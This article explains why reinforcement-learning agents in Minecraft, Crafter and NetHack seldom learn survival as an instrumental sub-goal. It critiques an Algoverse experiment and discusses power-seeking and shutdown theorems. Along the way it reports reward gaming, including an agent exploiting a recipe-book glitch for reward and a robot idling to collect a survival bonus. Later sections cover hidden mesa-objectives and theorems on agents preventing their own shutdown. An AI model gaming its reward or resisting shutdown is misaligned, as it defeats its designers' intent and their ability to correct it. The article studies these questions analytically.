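# Why reinforcement learning in open-ended worlds struggles to discover instrumental sub-goals such as survival

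## Background: learning from reward, open-ended worlds and instrumental sub-goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. After each action, the agent receives a reward but isn't told which action was correct. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high rewards become more common. Some of the hardest tests for such agents are open-ended worlds, environments with very many possible activities and no fixed route, such as the building game Minecraft.

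These worlds contain instrumental sub-goals, which are worth achieving only because they help the agent obtain reward later. Survival is the clearest example, since a dead agent collects no reward. An agent rewarded only for gathering items would usually gather more if it ate, took shelter at night and avoided lava. Yet agents often learn none of this, and in one Minecraft experiment an agent rewarded for hoarding items never learned to survive.

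### How an agent learns from reward

At each step of training, the environment is in some state, which in a game includes the map, the creatures on it, and the player's health and possessions. The agent picks an action from a fixed list. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that is very often zero. The agent picks actions according to its policy, usually written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights. An episode is one run of the environment, from a fresh start to death or a time limit. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), a study of an agent in the game Crafter, also calls episodes "lives".

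The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now until the episode ends, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86 when γ = 0.99. At 200 steps it counts as 0.13. The discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the return reaches, which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Discounting is equivalent to assuming that everything ends at the next step with probability 1−γ, so the horizon is also the agent's expected lifetime under that assumption.

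In this formula, the return after the final step is zero by definition, so an agent that dies loses exactly the discounted reward it would have collected afterwards. Death has no other effect on the return unless the designer adds a penalty for it.

Most algorithms also estimate a value function, V(s), which is the return to expect from state s under the current policy. A common way to learn it is the temporal-difference update:

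V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next state and η is a small step size. The bracket compares the old estimate with the reward that has just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If things went better than expected, the estimate for s goes up. In this way information about a reward travels backwards, first to the state just before it, then to the state before that. The algorithm can now score an action by its advantage: the return to expect after taking that action, minus the return to expect from the state in general.

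The current policy acts in the world, choosing its actions partly at random. The algorithm scores those actions, then raises the probability of the ones that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The updated policy acts again, and the loop continues for millions or billions of steps. The algorithm can only score behaviour that the policy has produced, so the learner has to try actions it does not yet know to be good. Getting it to do so is the problem of exploration. When a reward arrives, many earlier actions might have caused it, and working out which ones did is the problem of credit assignment.

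Three families of method come up repeatedly:

- Policy-gradient methods change the policy's weights directly, in the direction that raises the estimated return; the most widely used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far a single update can move the policy.
- Model-based methods first learn to predict the next state and reward, then use those predictions to plan or to practise.
- Behavioural cloning needs no reward at all, because it trains the policy to copy the recorded actions of a competent player.

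If a short horizon hides the benefits of staying alive, setting γ closer to 1 helps, but only up to a point. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on the dungeon game NetHack with a range of discount factors. Returns rose steadily up to γ = 0.9995, a horizon of 2,000 steps, and collapsed above it, probably because estimates of such distant reward become too noisy to learn from. Many experiments use values well below that. For instance, *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) used 0.99 for two of its three network designs and 0.999 for the third.

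### Four game worlds

Minecraft is a three-dimensional game in which the player gathers resources, crafts tools and builds in a randomly generated landscape. The player has a health bar and a hunger bar, which food refills. Lost health grows back by itself only while the hunger bar is nearly full, and health starts to drain once the hunger bar is empty. Monsters appear in the dark, which makes shelter valuable, and lava, long falls and deep water can kill the player. The game has no set goal, so a researcher has to decide what to reward.

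Minecraft is also slow to run, which matters because reinforcement learning needs enormous numbers of trials. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, measured the best speed they could get from several games on one desktop machine. A research version of Minecraft ran at 133 steps per second, even with random actions and no learning. Crafter reached 1,580 and NetHack 5,628, both while an agent was training. Their own game, Craftax, reached about 267,000. Much of the evidence about survival therefore comes from simpler worlds than Minecraft.

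*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft built for this kind of research. Each episode takes place in a new world, a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the agent sees only a small area around itself. It can choose from 17 actions. Food, water and rest run down over time. The agent restores them by eating cows or home-grown fruit, drinking from lakes, and sleeping where monsters cannot reach it. If any of them hits zero, health, which has a maximum of nine points, starts to fall. Zombies are more numerous at night, when the agent also sees poorly, so its survival can depend on having a cave or other shelter. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

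In each episode of Crafter, the agent earns a reward of +1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements, which include collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe, eating and drinking. It also loses 0.1 for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every point regained. There is no separate penalty for dying.

Craftax keeps these rules and adds nine floors joined by ladders, 19 kinds of creature compared with Crafter's three, 43 actions and 65 achievements. The player still has to eat, drink and sleep, and now needs armour and better weapons to survive on the lower floors. Each achievement is worth between 1 and 8 points. In early trials every achievement was worth 1, and agents learned to stay out of the dungeons because they usually died soon after entering. Matthews and colleagues therefore raised the reward for the harder achievements to make the descent worth the risk. This shows that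 agents can learn to avoid some dangers fairly easily, at least when death quickly follows the mistake. Craftax remained hard for a long time. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best single agent at that point averaged 18% of the maximum reward.

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. The player must descend through more than 50 randomly generated levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor and escape with it, and death is permanent. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a research environment with 93 actions, including eating and praying. Hunger grows every turn. *PRO-LONG* (2026) tests language-model agents on the game and gives them the essentials in their instructions: hunger goes from Hungry to Weak to Fainting, the player should eat before reaching Weak, old corpses may be rotten,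 and prayer can rescue a player in an emergency, but only at long intervals.

*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) explains that to eat food from its pack, an agent must choose the eat command and then press the key for a particular item. Many reduced action lists leave out that second key, so an agent using one cannot eat from its pack however well it learns. The paper adopts a fix in which the game picks an item at random after each eat command. When an agent starves, researchers should check for limits like this before blaming the learning algorithm.

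A fall in deaths from one cause does not necessarily mean that agents have learned to avoid it. Küttler and colleagues found that their agents starved less often as training went on. They attributed this to the agents starting to go deeper and fight, which made them more likely to die in combat before they starved.

### Aim, milestone and instrumental sub-goal

When people discuss an agent's goals in these games, they can easily confuse the rewarded aim, rewarded milestones and instrumental sub-goals. The rewarded aim is the final outcome the designer rewards, such as stones or a high score. A rewarded milestone is a step towards that aim that the designer also rewards. An instrumental sub-goal may also be a step towards the aim, but it brings no reward itself and is valuable only because it makes later reward possible.

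Eating can be an aim, a milestone or an instrumental sub-goal, depending on the reward. The NetHack environment includes a task that rewards eating, which makes eating the aim, though characters who start with a full pack can eat everything at once and risk choking to death. In Crafter, eating the first cow of an episode is a milestone worth +1, while eating a second unlocks nothing and is mostly instrumental. When NetHack rewards exploring the map instead, every meal is instrumental.

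Eating a second cow in Crafter can still earn some reward, because a well-fed player regains lost health and each regained point brings 0.1. These rewards are small. A player that falls from full health to death loses only 0.9, while the achievements give up to 22 in total. But an agent that eats in Crafter has received some reward for eating, so its success is weaker evidence about survival without reward than it first appears.

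Milestone rewards can also be a poor measure of progress toward the goal. The usual reward in NetHack is the change in the game's score, yet *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out that expert players can win while keeping their score low. Matthews and colleagues rewarded exploration of the map instead, because an agent can accumulate points by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear.

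The environment and the reward determine whether survival helps to obtain the reward, and there are theorems about when the best possible policy will favour it. Whether a given agent learns to survive is a separate question. A player who already understands hunger can work out that food is useful, but a freshly initialised network contains no information about food and has to learn it through reward during training.

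### The stone collector

A small invented example, the stone collector, makes it possible to put numbers on all this. Its rules are as follows.

- The agent has ten actions. One of them mines, and yields one stone on average, worth +1.
- Energy lasts 200 steps. At zero the agent dies and the episode ends.
- A meal refills energy. It takes five particular actions in a row.
- Eating earns no reward, and neither does being alive.

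An untrained agent that picks actions uniformly at random mines on about one step in ten, so it dies with roughly 20 stones unless it happens to eat. An agent that has learned to mine at every step dies with about 200. If that agent instead eats once, just before its energy runs out, it gives up five steps of mining but gets another 200 steps, and it finishes with about 395 stones before discounting. With more meals it could go on indefinitely.

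A competent miner in this world earns reward nearly all the time, so reward is far from sparse, which would mean that very few steps yield any. Eating is rewarded only indirectly, through stones that the agent mines later, and those stones look exactly like the ones it was mining before the meal.

The agent can learn to eat only if three conditions hold together. First, eating must raise the discounted return that the algorithm computes, even after accounting for the stones lost during the meal. Second, the agent must at least occasionally perform all five actions in the right order before it has any reason to. Third, the algorithm must credit the later stones to the meal rather than to the mining that directly preceded each of them. If any condition fails, the agent starves, and observing its death does not reveal which one failed.

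## The Minecraft experiment in which hoarding did not lead to survival

A team in the winter 2024 cohort of the Algoverse AI Research programme gave a Minecraft agent much the same problem as the stone collector's. The agent earned reward only for collecting items, in ordinary worlds with hunger, nights and monsters. The team hypothesised that it would learn to look after itself anyway, since a living agent can keep collecting. The agent became good at gathering items, but it kept dying.

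The team ran two companion experiments. One rewarded exploration and penalised damage and death, and that agent did learn to avoid hazards. The other rewarded an agent for obtaining the materials for an iron sword, one phase at a time, but that agent made no progress.

### Reward for items alone

The hoarding agent's reward had three tiers:

- +1 for each common item, such as wood, dirt, cobblestone or sand
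- +5 for each piece of coal, iron ore or planks
- +25 for each rare material, a tier the team labels "iron ore+", presumably meaning anything beyond iron ore

Eating, building a shelter and avoiding damage earned nothing.

The team started with a model from *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, because an untrained network would almost never complete Minecraft's longer tasks by chance. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) had first trained this model to copy human players, then used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe, one of the game's hardest tools to obtain.

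After training on the new reward, the agent collected both common and rare materials effectively, but it didn't eat or build shelters, and it consistently died when it faced hunger or the dangers of the night. The team suggests that the link between hoarding and survival was too indirect for the agent to discover through reward, and that the earlier diamond training had already narrowed what the agent would try. The team concludes that some complex behaviours may be "effectively unlearnable" by standard reinforcement learning alone, unless the agent gets demonstrations or carefully decomposed rewards. The end of the write-up drops the "may" and extends the claim even to agents with strong priors, meaning agents that start out with useful tendencies.

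The set-up makes the result less surprising. One log makes four planks, so if the reward counted crafted planks, the agent could turn a log worth 1 point into planks worth 20 without leaving the inventory screen. The starting model already began its episodes by chopping trees and making planks, so the agent could raise its score a lot by doing more of the same.

Hunger may also have been a weak threat. According to the games site TheGamer, starvation kills a player only on Hard difficulty. On Normal it stops draining health at half a heart, and on Easy at five hearts. The team describes its worlds only as standard survival worlds, which leaves the difficulty unclear. On Normal, a starving agent would die from the next blow or fall, so the link between missed meals and death would be less direct.

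### Reward for exploring, penalties for harm

For the companion experiment on survival, the team again started from the diamond-trained model but replaced the item rewards with these:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step alive | +0.0002 |
| Reaching an unexplored area of 4 by 4 blocks | +2 |
| Discovering a new biome (a type of landscape, such as desert) | +100 |
| Taking x points of damage | −2x |
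| Death | −300 |

It also started 70% of episodes at night, because agents that die at night and restart by day see too little of the dark.

This agent learned to travel into new areas while avoiding monsters, drowning and falls, and it behaved differently by day and by night. The team reports that it was significantly better than the starting model at crossing terrain and at detecting and avoiding monsters. The team's list of skills does not include eating or building shelters.

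The reward for being alive can't have contributed much. Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so an hour of life earned 14.4 points, about as much as walking into seven new areas. The agent would have needed nearly 21 hours to offset the penalty for one death. The penalties were much larger, and the agent received the damage penalty as soon as it was hurt. An agent that learns to dodge a zombie under this reward is learning what the designer rewards directly, much as the Craftax agents did when they learned to avoid dungeons that killed them quickly. So the experiment is good evidence that the model could learn to avoid some dangers, but weak evidence about whether it could discover survival as an instrumental sub-goal.

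The difference between the two agents also can't be attributed to the penalties alone, because the team changed what it rewarded as well. Exploration takes an agent away from its usual trees and mines and into different situations that require different actions.

### Five phases towards an iron sword

The third experiment tried one of the remedies the team recommends. It split the task of obtaining an iron sword into five phases, each with rewards for different materials the sword requires. Each later phase started with the weights trained in the previous one. The team set the rewards well above those in Baker and colleagues' work, hoping to override the model's existing behavior, and added penalties of 50 for death and 0.1 for every step.

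The agent made no meaningful progress. The team varied the main training settings over several orders of magnitude, and each time the agent either kept its old behaviour or degraded to random wandering.

This counts against the view that decomposing the reward is enough. Each intermediate step earned its own reward, and many of the steps were already familiar to the model. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) reports that the diamond-trained model makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes. An iron sword needs the same two materials, iron ingots and sticks, and fewer of each. If a phased reward could not teach a model that makes iron pickaxes to make iron swords, there is little reason to assume that a phased reward for eating and shelter would succeed.

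The failure may still reflect this training run more than decomposed rewards in general. The team reports training each phase for 10,000 steps in ten environments at once. If that was all the training, each phase had at most 100,000 steps of experience. Baker and colleagues used 16.8 billion frames to train an agent to craft a diamond pickaxe.

Until the agent could find items quickly, the penalties also favoured an early death, which the team cannot have wanted. An agent that survived 10,000 steps without finding a rewarded item lost 1,000 points to the time penalty, while an agent that died at once lost about 50. Discounting narrows this gap but does not close it. At γ = 0.999, the value Baker and colleagues used, a time penalty that never ends adds up to 0.1/(1 − 0.999) = 100 points, still twice the penalty for death.

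An agent can also earn item rewards by exploiting a bug in the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent built on the same Minecraft work that found a glitch in the recipe book. By clicking on an item and closing the inventory at the right moment, it could obtain the item and collect the reward without crafting anything. It then had no working tool to make the next item. Anyone repeating the sword experiment would need to rule out this glitch before drawing conclusions about learning.

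### A weak link or a narrow starting policy

The team's two explanations for the hoarding result, an indirect reward and a narrowed starting model, call for different remedies. If the link between eating and collecting items is too weak, a more varied agent would also fail, but if the starting model is the problem, the same item reward might work with a different one. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it used only one kind of reward and one starting model. The team also describes the outcome without giving survival times, numbers of deaths or the spread between training runs, so it is hard to tell whether the agent improved a little or not at all.

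Jucys and colleagues found independent evidence that the starting model was narrow. They watched it begin episode after episode by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs. With a tree directly in front of it, the model often gave the attack action a probability above 99.99%. An equivalent policy for the stone collector would mine with probability 0.9999 and split the rest equally among its nine other actions. From any given step, its chance of producing the five consecutive actions of a meal would be about 2 in 10²⁵, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a policy that picks all ten actions equally often.

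*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the diamond-trained model with two related models that had learned only by copying human play. Human judges rated videos of them on 30 Minecraft tasks, including hunting animals, sleeping in a bed and using a shield. The diamond-trained model came last of the seven contestants, and Cai and colleagues write that it had lost most abilities outside the route to diamonds. It looked for trees wherever they placed it. This behavior is more informative than the exact ranking, because none of the three models could take instructions, which kept them all low.

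The diamond training may have failed to teach survival because its episodes were too short. They lasted ten minutes, or 12,000 steps, and new Minecraft worlds begin in the morning. By the Algoverse team's figures, night falls at about step 13,000, so an agent would seldom have been on the surface at night and would have had little need of a shelter.

A narrow policy can recover, at least under a different kind of training. *STEVE-1* (2023) took four versions of the network, one of them untrained, and trained each on 100 million frames of gameplay. The version that had already been through reinforcement learning for diamonds generally performed best, so the network still contained much that was useful for other tasks. But this training copied recorded play, which gives the network an action to imitate at every step, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce an action only after the agent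 has tried it.

The control experiment would have been easy to set up, because the models trained only on human play are free to download from the code repository for OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). One of these models hunted animals and ate berries and mushrooms without any reward for it. Training that model on the same item reward would show whether eating continues and becomes more common when the agent already does it occasionally. A second run could start from the diamond-trained model and add a small reward for each meal. If that agent still never ate, the indirectness of the original reward could not be the only reason.

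### A hidden goal or a fixed habit

The team interprets the sword agent's resistance to new rewards as a sign of a "mesa-optimizer". The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, possibly with a different objective from the one its designers rewarded. The team believes the model learned its own goal in earlier training and kept pursuing it despite the new reward.

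The experiment does not test for an internal search or a stored objective. The team attributes to the model a goal of imitating its earlier behaviour, but a model with no goal would behave the same way if its training had failed to change it.

The training method can explain why the agent did not change, without appealing to a hidden goal. To stop the agent forgetting its skills, the Algoverse team penalized it for moving away from the policy of the previous phase. Baker and colleagues used a similar penalty and found that the agent could not properly learn the new reward when the penalty was strong, and lost what it already knew when the penalty was weak. These problems closely resemble the clinging and wandering that the Algoverse team saw. The policy also gave almost no probability to unfamiliar actions, which made it harder for the agent to change.

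The model's known behaviour fits habit better than planning, but it does not settle the question. Jucys and colleagues fixed a villager in brown clothes in place under some leaves, and in roughly 30% of episodes the model punched him to death, apparently mistaking him for a tree trunk. But when they gave the model enough logs for a crafting table at the start, it usually skipped the chopping and crafted with them, so it was not replaying one fixed sequence. *MultiSTEVE-1s* provides 140 retrained versions of the model and tools for analysing them, which researchers could use to look for a goal represented inside the network.

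### The argument in premises

The team's conclusion rests on a longer argument than its write-up spells out:

1. An agent that stays alive can collect more items, so survival raises the reward.
2. The reward for items is connected to eating and shelter too indirectly for standard reinforcement learning to find the connection.
3. A model already trained towards a diamond pickaxe hardly ever tries eating or sheltering, so further training has nothing to reinforce.
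4. Apart from demonstrations and decomposed rewards, nothing else would get such an agent to survive.

Therefore, standard reinforcement learning cannot teach survival through item rewards unless it has demonstrations or decomposed rewards to help it.

The team assumes that survival raises the reward. That seems likely if the game is long enough, but it depends on episode length and how heavily the algorithm discounts later items. The indirect link between survival and reward and the narrow model are both plausible explanations, and either alone could have caused the observed deaths. If the narrow model caused them all, the result is weak evidence about agents that start from a different model.

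The conclusion depends mostly on the claim that nothing else would work, which the experiments do not test. The team reports no hoarding run with a different starting model, a longer discount horizon, far more training or a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. The case for the two exceptions, decomposed rewards and demonstrations, is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. The sword agent had decomposed rewards and failed. The hoarding agent came from a model that had learned from about 70,000 hours of human play, and it starved anyway, so it is not enough for demonstrations to appear somewhere in an agent's training. A single agent that learned to eat for the sake of later reward, without demonstrations or a reward for eating, would disprove the claim that no other method works.

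## When staying alive raises the reward, and when it does not

Staying alive increases an agent's reward in some versions of a game but not in others, and a single setting, such as episode length, can determine whether it does.

Suppose the stone collector's episodes last 150 steps. Its energy lasts 200 steps, so it can't starve before the episode ends. If it mines at every step, it finishes with 150 stones. Each meal would reduce that total by five, so the best policy is never to eat.

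In an episode of 1,000 steps, the agent that never eats still dies at step 200, with 200 stones. An agent that eats whenever it has five steps of energy left needs four meals, which take up 20 steps of mining time, and finishes with 980 stones. In an episode of 205 steps, both agents finish with 200 stones, because the one meal takes five steps and lets the agent live five steps longer.

### What discounting hides

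Most algorithms maximise a discounted return, which can shrink the benefit of a long life even when the episode has no time limit. Take γ = 0.99. At the start of its life, an agent that will mine for 200 steps and then starve has a value of

(1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 86.6

If it will instead eat each time its energy is about to run out, it repeats a cycle of 195 steps of mining and five of eating for ever:

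(1 − 0.99¹⁹⁵) / [(1 − 0.99)(1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)] ≈ 99.2

At birth, living forever is worth only about 15% more than dying at step 200. But with five steps of energy left, mining until it runs out is worth about 4.9, while eating now is worth 0.99⁵ × 99.2 ≈ 94.3.

| γ | At birth, never eats | At birth, eats when needed | Five steps left, never eats | Five steps left, eats now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
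| 0.99 | 86.6 | 99.2 | 4.9 | 94.3 |
| 0.999 | 181.4 | 977.4 | 5.0 | 972.5 |

At γ = 0.95, a newborn agent gains almost nothing from ever eating, but a starving agent more than triples its value by eating a meal. Eating at the last minute stops raising the agent's value only when γ falls below about 0.87, a horizon of less than eight steps.

A short horizon can remove the reason to plant or build while leaving a strong reason to eat when hungry. Suppose the only food comes from a farm, which the agent must plant at birth for the crop to ripen in time, and which then feeds it for good. At γ = 0.99, the farm is worth planting only if the work takes 13 steps or fewer. Yet the same agent, about to starve with food in front of it, should be willing to give up as many as 68 steps of mining for one meal. At γ = 0.999, the farm would be worth planting even if the work took up all the time before the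 first meal. A shelter built in daylight for the coming night has the same structure, since the work comes now and the benefit much later.

### Death as a hidden reward

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual way to account for an early ending in the return, which is to treat it as a move into a state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. Whether those zeros are good or bad for the agent depends on the rewards it would have received by staying alive.

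If an agent earns a constant c points per step, its discounted future reward is c/(1 − γ) as long as it stays alive. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step makes this total 100, which the agent loses if it dies. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the total is −10, and the agent can avoid that loss by dying.

For this reason, adding a seemingly harmless constant to every step's reward can change the best policy. If a task never ends, the constant raises or lowers the return of every policy equally, so the best policy stays the same. If the agent can die, the constant rewards or penalizes staying alive, depending on its sign. Suppose the designer of the 1,000-step stone world subtracts one point per step to make the agent work faster. An agent that eats four times ends with 980 − 1,000 = −20 points, and an agent that starves ends with 200 − 200 = 0. Starving is now the best policy, though the designer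 never mentioned food or death. Eating is the better policy only if the penalty is below 0.975 points per step. The iron-sword agent faced the same kind of penalty and had no steady reward to offset it.

Rewarding an agent for staying alive can also lead it to neglect its task. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forwards, with a bonus for staying upright. In one version, without discounting or information about the time left, the robot learned to stay in place and collect the bonus instead of moving forwards.

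### Time limits and respawning

An agent has less to lose from death as the end of the episode approaches. Pardo and colleagues show this with a two-state task. The agent can wait in the first state for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1, but after jumping it cannot leave and loses a point at every later step. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last moment. When the hopping robot's input included the time left, it learned to throw itself forwards just before the limit, gaining distance from a fall that would have ended the episode early if there had been more time. In a third task, a driver stuck in a queue could wait safely or overtake with a 10% chance of a fatal crash, and agents that knew the time left learned to adjust how much risk they took accordingly.

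The best stone collector would likewise stop eating after step 800, but to do so it needs to know the current step. If an agent observes only its energy and surroundings, step 795 and step 995 look identical when it has five steps of energy left. Yet a meal brings in 195 more stones at step 795 and loses five at step 995. When training mixes the two cases, the estimated value of a meal is an average that is wrong for both.

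Researchers often cut episodes short for a different reason, to give the agent more varied experience, and don't mean the time limit to be part of the task. A common mistake is to let the algorithm treat this cut-off as a death. Pardo and colleagues propose using the last reward r alone as the target for the value update after a real death, but r + γV(s′) after a time-out, so that the estimated value of the last state accounts for the rewards the agent could have received after the cut-off. With this change, a hopping robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

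The correction would not help a stone collector whose episodes always stop at step 150. That agent always has at least 50 steps of energy left, so it never starves. Its value estimates would drift towards 100, the value of mining for ever, and eating would still seem to waste five steps. The agent has to experience hunger before any correction can help it learn how hunger affects its reward. Pardo and colleagues recommend randomising the states in which episodes begin, which here would mean starting some of them with the energy nearly gone.

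Respawning can make starving better than eating. If a dead stone collector reappears at once with full energy, and its stones keep counting towards the same return, dying restores its energy without the five steps a meal takes. The best policy is then to starve every 200 steps. If reappearing takes longer than eating, eating gives the higher return again. Starting a new episode after each death does not have this effect, because the return for the old episode stops there.

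Minecraft normally revives a dead player with a full hunger bar. The player drops its possessions, but if the reward counts items as the agent picks them up, the agent keeps the points it has earned and might even earn more by collecting what it dropped. A researcher who wants death to matter has to end the episode at death, penalise the loss, or use the game's Hardcore mode, which according to Fandom allows the player only one life.

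### How long a Minecraft player can go without food

According to the player guide *Tutorial:Hunger management*, a careful player can carry on normally with an empty hunger bar on Easy and Normal, where starvation alone doesn't kill. On Hard, where it can, how long the bar takes to empty matters.

According to *Hunger*, an article copied from the Minecraft Wiki, a new player has 20 points on the hunger bar plus 5 points of saturation, a hidden reserve that runs down first. Actions add to an exhaustion counter, and every 4 units of exhaustion remove one point, so the bar is empty after 100 units.

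| Action | Exhaustion | Amount that adds up to 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0 | No limit |
| Breaking a block | 0.005 | 20,000 blocks |
| Jumping | 0.05 | 2,000 jumps |
| Sprinting one metre | 0.1 | 1,000 metres |
| Landing a blow | 0.1 | 1,000 blows |
| Healing one health point | 6 | About 17 points |

Sprinting and healing can't empty the hunger bar by themselves, because sprinting stops at 6 hunger points and healing stops below 18.

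An agent that walks, breaks a block every second and jumps every two seconds builds up 0.03 units per second, so its food lasts about 56 minutes. In a ten-minute episode, the length Baker and colleagues used to train their diamond agent, it would build up 18 units, which removes four points, all from the hidden reserve. The hunger bar would still be full when the episode ended, so the agent would have no more reason to eat than the stone collector has in 150 steps.

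The game version also matters. Before Minecraft 1.11, breaking a block drained the hunger bar five times as much, and jumping four times as much. The same routine would have emptied the bar in about 13 minutes, or sooner if walking is included, since walking also drained it then.

An agent that keeps getting hurt needs food much earlier. Healing six health points (three hearts) brings a new player's hunger below 18, and healing then stops until the player eats. For most gathering agents, food is valuable mainly because it lets them heal, so they can survive a later fall or attack and keep collecting. This chain is longer than the one from a meal to another 200 steps of mining, and part of it depends on whether a monster happens to appear.

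Once the hunger bar is empty, a Minecraft player on Hard difficulty loses one health point every four seconds, so a player at full health dies after 80 seconds, or 1,600 steps. For an agent that collects items at a steady rate, a death t steps away reduces the discounted return by a fraction γᵗ. DreamerV3, a model-based agent tested in Minecraft, uses a discount horizon of 333 steps, about 17 seconds of play. With that horizon, a death 1,600 steps away reduces the return by less than 1%, compared with about 20% at γ = 0.999.

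The incentive to survive grows quickly as death approaches. With two health points left, an agent with the 333-step horizon has about eight seconds to live and stands to lose around 62% of its return. Eating takes 1.6 seconds, so an agent carrying bread can still save itself. An agent that first has to find and kill a cow probably can't. When it still had time to hunt, avoiding a later death would have added almost nothing to its return.

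Lava and monsters can kill within seconds at any difficulty setting that includes them, so an agent has a reason to avoid them even over a short horizon. The assumption that survival raises the reward is therefore much safer for avoiding danger than for eating, and an experiment that treats both as "survival" can't show that the assumption holds for each.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

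Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that survival is useful for almost any aim. This is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this idea mathematically.

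Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, knows which state it is in, and follows an optimal policy, one that no other policy can beat. Each state carries a reward. Death or shutdown is a terminal state, which leads only back to itself. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there, taken over many possible reward functions R:

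POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R is the value of the state under the best policy for R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state forever or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

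The result about death concerns what is optimal for "most" reward functions, in a technical sense. A tendency holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the tendency as oppose it.

For example, an agent might end up permanently in one of three states: dead, in a mine or in a meadow. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Death has the highest reward in two of them, and a living state has it in the other four. The proof also rearranges rewards. For every assignment that makes death best, exchanging the rewards of death and a living state produces one that makes living best, so death is never best in more assignments than living is. If the agent can stay permanently in at least two living states, death is best in fewer assignments for some sets of rewards.

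Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid terminal states when the agent maximises its average reward per step, which is the limiting case as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes open, so most ways of rewarding the game's states favour staying alive. Turner and colleagues also have related results for every discount factor, but these require a much stricter symmetry, in which one choice must open up a copy of everything the other opens up.

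These results help little with the stone collector. The theorem allows a reward function to reward the agent for being dead, whereas the usual training formula sets the reward after death to zero. More importantly, a researcher who wrote the reward function doesn't have to count hypothetical ones. The calculation above shows directly that eating raises the reward in a 1,000-step episode but not in a 150-step one, and that a penalty of one point per step reverses the result.

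### Objections to the theorems

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. He lets the agent care about every detail of how things turn out, including which action it took. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is fatal. In a series of choices, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later, but he argues that this is different from a bias towards survival.

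His example is a repeated game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with playing, so an agent that picks a plan according to random desires and sticks to it will probably play.

A reward for items is less open to this objection, because it ignores how the agent got the items. But Gallow also distinguishes what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. At γ = 0.99, for example, the stone collector would be better off with a farm, but it shouldn't plant one if planting takes 14 steps. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent may have several goals, and that staying alive can help with one and hinder another. He discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley,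 which shows that, under six assumptions about preferences, an agent will prevent its own shutdown if it prefers what follows when it keeps running, and will cause the shutdown if it prefers what follows when it is shut down. An agent taxed at every step likewise chooses by comparing the two futures.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mainly criticises the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Most of the paper concerns whether AI systems would disempower humanity, but two of its objections bear on survival in general. The first is that the count of options depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland now offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most reward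 functions favour going there. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same. Thorstad answers that this reply gives up the counting that the original result relies on. Ordinary game training avoids the problem because the agent gets zero reward after death, however many states a designer divides death into.

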